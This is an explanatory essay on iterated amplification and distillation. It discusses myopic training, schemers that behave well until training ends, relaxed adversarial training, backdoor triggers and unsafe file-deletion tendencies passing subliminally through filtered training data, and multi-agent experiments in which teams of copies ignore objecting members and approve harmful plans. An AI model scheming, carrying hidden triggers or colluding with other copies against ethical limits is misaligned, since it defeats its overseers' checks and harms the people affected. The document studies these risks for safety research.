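In Hubinger's favour, the imitation loss never rewards a model for the effects of its answers, so it doesn't encourage the model to aim at influencing the world. But it doesn't discourage that aim either, if models with and without it imitate the team equally well. The two sides agree that a myopic model would be useful but disagree about whether myopic training is likely to produce one. Some who doubt this still favour myopic training, because a small mistake in a reward for long-term results can make a catastrophe earn a high reward, whereas a small mistake in rating single actions probably won't.

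The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that goals that extend beyond a training episode become more likely when designers use short episodes to produce long-term optimisation. Iterated amplification could well do this, since the team's best answer to a hard question is often a long-term plan. Yudkowsky objects more broadly. He thinks powerful reasoning and attention to long-term consequences go together, so imitating a dangerous kind of reasoning doesn't make it safe.

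Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed a present-day form of myopic training called MONA. David Lindner says in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025) that it trains a model to choose each action by a human's sense of whether actions of that kind are generally good. This is meant to stop the model from learning to cheat in ways that take several steps. MONA controls which actions are rewarded in training, and the dispute about what aims the model ends up with applies to it too.

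The same question arises when the teacher itself may have bad aims. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a powerful model that may be a schemer, one that behaves well so that it can pursue other aims later. Designers could try to remove the scheming by training a weaker, trusted model on carefully chosen examples of the powerful model's work. The student might become a schemer too, or it might only predict what a schemer would do.

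Redwood Research thinks the second outcome could be substantially safer. The student might be unsure which of many possible schemers it was imitating. These schemers would have different plans, some bad enough for people to notice, and none would control the student's internal workings. But the examples may contain so much information about the teacher that training recreates its internal structure, even if no single example shows a bad action. A worse possibility for iterated amplification is that training might tend to turn any sufficiently capable model that appears to perform well into a schemer. The distilled model could then have aims that the team lacked, however good the team was.

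### Preparing for situations that nobody can create

A model can do well on average but behave terribly on some rare input. Designers commonly look for such inputs through adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for questions that make the model misbehave, and the model then trains on them. But some of these questions are impossible to write in advance. For example, if a model plans to misbehave only when it sees proof that training is over, the adversary may be unable to produce convincing proof.

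Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, makes the adversary's task easier by requiring it only to describe a type of situation, such as "the model has seen proof that training is over". The team then studies the model to estimate how likely it is to act unacceptably in that situation, and penalises it accordingly. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger adopts Christiano's standard that a model is good enough if it always behaves acceptably and gets a high reward on average.

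In his version of imitative amplification, M trains on two things at once. Roughly, it minimises

D + λC,

where D is the distance between M's answers and the team's, C is the team's estimate of the chance that M will cause a catastrophe, and λ sets how much this estimate counts. For all four of the flight-booking models, D is zero, so only C can favour one over another. If the team sees that the fourth model is waiting for training to end, C goes up and training moves away from that model. If the team can't see this, the term makes no difference.

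Hubinger would have the team check for myopia here too, because myopia should be easier to recognise than a future catastrophe. A penalty throughout training could turn a model away from deception before it learns to hide anything, but may take much more of the team's time than occasional inspections. The penalty should lead more models to pass the check, though some may learn to pass it without being myopic.

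### What a student picks up from harmless answers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can learn more than its examples visibly contain, which makes all these safeguards harder to design. They told a language model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. The second model was more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

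The effect is real, but it depends heavily on how the model is trained and prompted. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. Like Cloud and colleagues in their tests of such models, they used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. In one series of experiments, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers, but only when given the same opening instructions as in training. Without any instructions, the figure was about 13%. The size of the addition also mattered, and the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights.

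Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came closer to the conditions of iterated amplification, because their students learned from correct answers to real questions. They used 22 short scenarios to train two versions of one model, one to accept a risk of harm to people in order to get a job done and the other to avoid that risk. Both versions and the original then answered thousands of science and technology questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and used them to train students built on different base models. The table shows how often each model avoided harm in a separate test, where it played a manager choosing between a business goal and someone's safety.

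| | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Its Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Its Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The students learned their teachers' attitude to risk along with the science. Much of the effect came from about 2% of the tokens in the answers, at points where the two teachers would have written different things. Without these tokens, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23 points to 10. Neither having another model reword all the answers nor further training to prefer safe behaviour removed the effect. Students that wrote their own answers and got only scores from the teacher also picked up the attitude, though less strongly.

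The effect was weaker with a second family of teachers, and the students didn't consistently become more or less willing to help with harmful requests. Still, the effect is partly good news for iterated amplification, since a team's caution might also pass to the next model through ordinary answers.

The worrying case is a harmful tendency that reaches the student even though its training data has been filtered. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. They then gave it 400 safe tasks, such as listing the contents of a folder, discarded every record that mentioned deletion or anything like it, and trained a student on the rest. Given a vague task such as "dealing with a suspicious file", the student chose a destructive action first 35.5%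 of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. When the student could look around before acting and its actions had real effects in a simulated system, 33.9% of attempts ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% without the training.

The results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three repetitions of the first test. Dang and colleagues also found that some of the increase in that test came from distillation in general rather than from the teacher's bias, but this part vanished once the agents could investigate before acting. An AI auditor that read the records one by one did not prevent the transfer. The filter had removed between 39% and 84% of what the biased teachers wrote and almost nothing from the comparison teachers, so the remaining set was unusual as a whole even though each record looked harmless.

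This suggests one way for a distilled model to acquire an aim that its team lacks. Suppose every copy of A[3] is too quick to delete files, but H always stops it in time. The team never deletes anything it should keep, so judging by its behaviour, it lacks this tendency. But the copies write most of the text that A[4] learns from, and A[4] may pick up the tendency without H's habit of stopping it. None of these experiments used a team, so this is a guess, though researchers could test it quite cheaply. Nief and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both used LoRA, so it would be worth testing with full training too.

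Some traits hardly transfer through text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave teachers a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them refuse any request containing certain trigger words. The teachers followed the rule at least 99% of the time. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers to ordinary requests refused at most 3% of requests with the trigger. But one student that learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token refused 85.5%, although it had never seen an example of the rule at work. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a rule which applies only in rare cases has little effect on ordinary text. If so, designers who worry about a hidden trigger in one of the team's members should distil from the team's answers alone, as the 2018 experiments did, even if the model would learn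 faster from the probabilities.

It may be harder to pass on good habits deliberately. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to train small models to check their work and admit uncertainty by having them learn from several teachers with different personalities. The first results looked good but did not hold up in more careful retests.

Iterated amplification would also repeat the distillation step many times. In Tang and Yen's strongest case, the gap between the two students was 88% as large as the gap between their teachers. If each student became the next teacher and passed on the same share, a little under 30% of the original gap would be left after ten rounds. With the Granite students' share of 75%, about 5% would be left. Recklessness would fade this way, and so would caution unless the team restored it in every round.

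## What happens when language models delegate to copies of themselves?

All of these students learned from single models, but in iterated amplification the student learns from a team. When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about such teams in 2018, neither had much evidence. Researchers have since given the kind of work that amplification depends on to teams of people, and then to teams of language models.

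### Ten minutes each

The research organisation Ought (2018) started the Factored Cognition project to learn whether people can answer difficult questions together when each does a small piece of work without knowing the big picture.

That autumn, Ought ran a relay in which programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. Each programmer had ten minutes before passing a shared document and the code to someone new. The 103 programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, whereas one programmer working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes to solve a puzzle.

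Players spent much of that time catching up. One remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the entire turn reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain, with 41 players, failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. But most players had little practice and spread their time over too many puzzles. Ought concluded only that inexperienced teams are probably less efficient when they work this way.

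Ought (2020) then tested whether people can judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. The judges, who never saw the review, each assessed individual steps of the argument, and the team accepted a claim only if every step passed.

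Judges who saw only the claim could do no better than guess. With two levels of evidence, the team accepted 11 of 49 claims, and 10 of those were true, though it also rejected 14 true claims. The team looks cautious and fairly reliable at this pass mark, which Ought chose after seeing the results. With a different pass mark, only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. Ebert's review calls them "kids" and "brats", so a judge who sees only those words may well believe the claim. Ebert meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but the evidence was scattered through the review and no short quotation could disprove the claim.

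### What nobody can hand over

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that failures like the relay's were predictable. In a deliberately one-sided post, he argued that companies have a strong financial incentive to divide mental work well but do it badly, as anyone who has worked in one knows. He also argued that most people in a bureaucracy already mean well, so replacing them with well-meaning copies of one person wouldn't help much. In his view, the scarce resource is good interfaces, which are ways of splitting a problem so that people can work on one part without knowing much about the others.

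He also argued that some work is impossible to delegate. Suppose H can't tell a real expert on bridges from an impressive fake. H could ask a copy to pick the expert, but the copy can't tell either, and H has no way to recognise an adviser who can. Wording a question causes a similar problem, because the words only approximate what H wants to know. If the wording is wrong, everyone below H works on the wrong question, and nobody can tell.

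Wentworth's third worry was memetic selection, as in cousin_it's universal answer. An answer presented as something the person at the top urgently needs to hear may spread up the tree even if everyone is honest.

Wei Dai replied that economists' explanations of why firms are inefficient depend on people having different interests, and copies with the same aims wouldn't have that problem. Wentworth answered that he had seen coordination fail in startups of about 20 people who shared a goal. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that designers could work out a detailed way of cooperating once and use it for every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the plan depends on it, proposals should say so and people should test it. (Shah had predicted before the relay that ten minutes would be too short for the harder puzzles.)

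Another participant suggested that H could forward the question unchanged to many teams that would criticise one another's work, instead of splitting it. Wentworth objected that if nobody knows what the teams are overlooking, watching them work won't reveal it.

His argument is strongest for questions whose answers can't be checked independently, which are the ones iterated amplification is meant for, and weaker for work that a program or an experiment can test. The relay is also weaker evidence about language models than about people, because a model can read ten pages of notes in seconds.

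### Splits designed by a person

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought moved from teams of people to language models. A developer splits a task into a few calls to a model, runs them on examples with known answers, finds the call that went wrong, and splits or rewrites that call. For instance, to find out what placebo a medical trial used, the first version picks the most relevant section of the paper and asks the model about it. If that fails, the developer might add a step that lists every experiment in the paper and asks about each.

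This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on placebos, from 53% to 70% on whether participants stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about papers in language processing. Most of the gain came from helping the model use long documents. However, a person designed the splits and always had the right answers to check them against.

Combining answers is also a separate skill. Reppert and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that had answered all of a question's subquestions correctly still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time.

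### A model that calls itself

By 2025, language models could write their own code for splitting up a task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which a program stores a long input and gives the model only its length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and sends pieces to further model calls. The program also stores the results, so the lead call can combine thousands of them without reading each one.

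Suppose the text is a list of 1,000 questions, and the task is to find every pair in which both questions are about places. The lead call can write a loop that uses another call to identify what each question is about, and a few more lines of code that check all 499,500 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the lead and had it call the smaller GPT-5-mini, so it was not calling exact copies of itself. At depth 0, the lead can write code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths, the models it calls can also call models. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets.

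| | Questions about code | Search through 1,000 documents | Answer depends on nearly every line | Answer depends on nearly every pair of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24 ($0.13) | 0 (too long) | 44 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Depth 0 | 58 ($0.18) | 88 ($0.44) | 36 ($0.37) | 44 ($0.69) |
| Depth 1 | 62 ($0.11) | 91 ($0.99) | 56 ($0.43) | 58 ($0.33) |
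| Depth 2 | 66 ($0.15) | 92 ($0.55) | 57 ($1.10) | 66 ($0.33) |
| Depth 3 | 58 ($0.15) | 92 ($0.51) | 58 ($0.51) | 76 ($0.39) |

GPT-5 can hold 272,000 tokens at once, so a single call can't do the document search that the composite did. But most of the improvement came from the code, since code without delegation already scored 88. Delegation matters more when the answer depends on nearly every line, because each line has to be understood and a keyword search can't do that. The texts in the last column fit easily into GPT-5's window, yet GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing. Adding code raised the score to 44, and three levels of calls raised it to 76. The three-level version cost about two and a half times as much as GPT-5 alone, but only a little over half as much as code without delegation.

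A few runs cost far more than the average. In the third task at depth 2, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25.

Delegation helps less when the lead model is less reliable. With the open model Qwen3-Coder as the lead, the score on questions about code fell from 66 without delegation to 44 at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and each further level of delegation made it more likely that one would spoil the result.

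How a model splits a problem can matter more than whether it can delegate. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 39% alone and 51% as a recursive model, but on the mathematics problems among them its score fell from 26% to 6%. Adding hints on how to split the problems raised the recursive model's mathematics score to 32% and its overall score to 66%. This supports Wentworth's view that good splits are hard to find, but also shows that a person can sometimes supply them with little effort.

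*Recursive Language Models* presents this as a way to handle long texts, but the structure is close to weak HCH. The formal definition in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) shows the resemblance. When the network writes a question between two special markers, it pauses, and a fresh copy starts with only that question. The copy can call further copies in the same way, and it ends when it returns an answer. If the calls never lead back to a final answer, the output is undefined, as HCH's answer is when Hugh keeps passing his question on. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same design and describes the waiting copies as a stack, where the network can access only the top one.

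### A lead model and its helpers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which Claude Opus 4 plans a search and several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 carry out parts of it at the same time. On Anthropic's own test of research questions, this team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the work and found them, while the single model searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

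The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and nearly four times as many as a single agent with tools. On a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says such teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem.

A single model might do as well as a team if it could think for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one model and five kinds of team the same number of tokens to reason about questions that required linking several facts. They averaged the results over four models and two sets of questions. With 500 tokens, a single model got 39.0% right, compared with 38.0% for two models that debated, 37.6% for a chain of workers, and 34.2% for workers that took separate parts of the question.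 Teams did better than the single model with only 100 tokens, but that is too few for much reasoning.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single model has read and worked out, and M the messages that a team would make from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and then reason from them just as the rest of the team would, so a perfect reasoner with C can't do worse than the team. Real models lose track of long texts, however, and a short message may then be more useful than the long original. This fits the results for recursive models, which had their largest advantage on inputs that were very long or very dense.

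A customer with a fixed budget should compare systems at equal cost. That comparison is less decisive for iterated amplification, which deliberately uses more computation. The more important question there is whether a team uses the extra computation better than one model would.

Whether delegating helps depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design with the same tools and amount of computation. On financial analysis, which splits into fairly separate parts, the best kind of team did 80.8% better than one agent. On finding information on the web, the best kind did 9.2% better. On planning in a game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Agents that worked independently multiplied errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator that checked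 their work multiplied them 4.4 times.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent got more than 45% of a task right. Their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, so 45% is a rough guide. Each round of iterated amplification is supposed to make the single copy better, so on a fixed set of tasks, teams would soon do no better than a single copy. The designers would need harder tasks in every round, and those tasks would have to divide into subtasks as cleanly as the easier ones did.

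Coordinating larger teams also takes more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams of models built web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the total kept rising as the team grew.

### How teams fail

Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question. When the lead model gave a short request for research on the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the 2021 car chip crisis, and two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then taught the lead to give each helper a goal, a format for its answer and clear limits on its task.

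In 2025 Cemri and colleagues studied over 1,600 records of agent teams built with seven popular frameworks. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: design flaws, such as unclear roles or missing constraints; breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting goals; and poor checking of the results. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models won't remove all of these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even when its members are excellent.

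A list of failures doesn't show whether one copy working alone would have done better, or which failures to expect from a given design. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* mentions a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which a single agent with the same tools and documents often matched or beat a team at much lower cost. A failure may also have several causes, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label for each. It warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable team look trustworthy.

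*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that teamwork can change how often a model's existing faults appear and can also produce faults that no member has alone. If this applies to ethical faults as well as mistakes, safety tests of individual members could be misleading.

### One consultant or a whole firm

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to one copy of a model and to a team of copies with different roles.

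Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a consulting proposal, each based on a case in which a US agency had taken action against a company. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits. Countrywide Financial had once pursued the same goals through discriminatory lending. The team's managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, while the single model received a list of the same roles and acted out the discussion by itself. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other selected hospital patients for sepsis treatment, which was expensive.

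Another model graded the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the published principles on which Anthropic trains Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored higher than the single model's on business value and lower on ethics. People who rated a sample of 74 proposals agreed, giving the single model's proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 and the teams' proposals 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. The single model refused more often, and a refusal counts as perfectly ethical, but this explains only about 22% of the gap in ethics.

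In the transcripts, copies with a broad role raised objections, while copies with a narrow job, such as a financial forecast or a web search, did it without objecting. When a copy objected, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, so the copy that wrote the proposal heard mostly from those with no objections. The objections were filtered out even though nobody had set out to write a harmful proposal, which is a small example of the selection that Wentworth described.

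In the software teams, one copy came up with a way to choose articles that maximised false stories, and asked another copy to approve it. The second copy had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Single models usually added safeguards to the news program, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, but the teams almost never did.

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how the ethics scores changed, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

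| Task | Change for one model | Change for the team | How far the team still trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.07 | +0.50 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.21 | +0.21 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.02 | +0.17 | 0.01 |

On the consulting tasks, the single model's score hardly changed from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, while the team's rose by half the scale. Tests of single copies alone would not have revealed the problem with Opus 4.1 or its near disappearance with Opus 4.5. On news recommendations, the newer model did better both alone and in a team, but the gap between single-model and team scores stayed just as wide.

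The gap doesn't appear in every model. Claude Sonnet 4's was about as large as Opus 4.1's, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics either way, and its gap appeared in only some tasks. GPT-5-mini had trouble writing emails in the right format, so its teams were bad at business too. The researchers also designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, so the scores don't measure how often teams misbehave in ordinary work.

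These results are a reason not to assume Christiano's first claim, that amplification preserves alignment, but they don't refute it. The teams had no H, and their instructions weren't designed to pass on the reasons for each task. Dividing up the work more carefully might give better results. But the most obvious remedy, asking copies to review each other's work, did not close the gap.

It's also hard to see how tests of single copies could predict how a team of them will behave. These tests usually give the copy a whole problem, so they can't show how it would handle one part. Testing it on parts wouldn't be enough either, because a request for house prices is harmless on its own, but another copy could use the figures to decide which customers a bank should turn away.

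### What evaluators put to the test

Evaluators of AI capabilities have long tested more than a bare model. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, defined an "agent" in its 2024 tests of GPT-4o as a model with a particular scaffold, the software that passes the model information and carries out its commands. In 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect compared how well models could reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, and listed the software each competing model ran in. Claude Fable 5, for instance, ran in Claude Code and closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point of 3,290 steps and the human record of 2,600.

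*SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well a lead model directs others. The lead creates helpers as it works and chooses each one's role, underlying model, tools and instructions. Nobody can list the team's members in advance, so testing one team may reveal little about the team the same lead creates for the next task.

Safety research has been slower to make this change. Shen and colleagues say that most of it considers only individual models. They note that the model card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, does cover safety when the model acts as an agent. But the gap in news recommendations was as wide for Opus 4.5 as for its predecessor.

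An evaluator's choice of what to test can greatly change the result. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on the search through 1,000 documents, it scored 0 with the documents in the prompt and 84 with them in a file. An evaluator who tried only the first arrangement would have reported that Opus 4.1 can't do the task. The consulting tests found a similar difference in conduct. On the proposals that people also rated, the automatic grader gave single models an average of 0.85 for ethics and teams an average of 0.42. A safety report on the same model could therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on whether the evaluator tested it alone or in a team.

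### Does any of these systems complete the loop?

Most of the systems above do the amplification but not the distillation. Anthropic says it improved its research agents mainly by rewriting their instructions, and Shen and colleagues built their teams from models already on the market.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trains the lead model of its Kimi K2.5 system on the team's work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reviews many such systems and identifies this as the only one from industry whose developer has explicitly disclosed training the lead by reinforcement learning. The lead can direct up to 100 helpers through 1,500 steps, and in the later K2.6 up to 300 helpers through 4,000. One training measure penalises the lead for dividing up work without making faster progress. Unlike distillation, which would train the model to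 do the work without helpers, this training teaches it to direct them.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models to work recursively. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 records of runs in which the far larger Qwen3-Coder led and Qwen3-8B answered its calls. Qwen3-8B's scores as the lead model then rose by a median of 28%. They trained Qwen3-4B on its own recursive runs, rewarding correct answers. After training on texts of 64,000 tokens, it could handle harder texts of a million tokens.

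Qwen3-4B comes closest to the loop, because it learned from the results of a team that it led. But it still needs the team after training, and its reward came from answers that the researchers already knew. To complete the loop, the researchers would have to train the model to give the team's answers in a single call, then build the next team from the improved model. Luo and colleagues did the first half when they distilled a debate into one model, but they didn't build a new team from the result.

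A single call can't read a text longer than the model's context window, however well the model has learned from its team. Reading such a text is one of the clearest examples of a task that a team can do but one copy can't, and distillation can't pass that ability on to a single copy.
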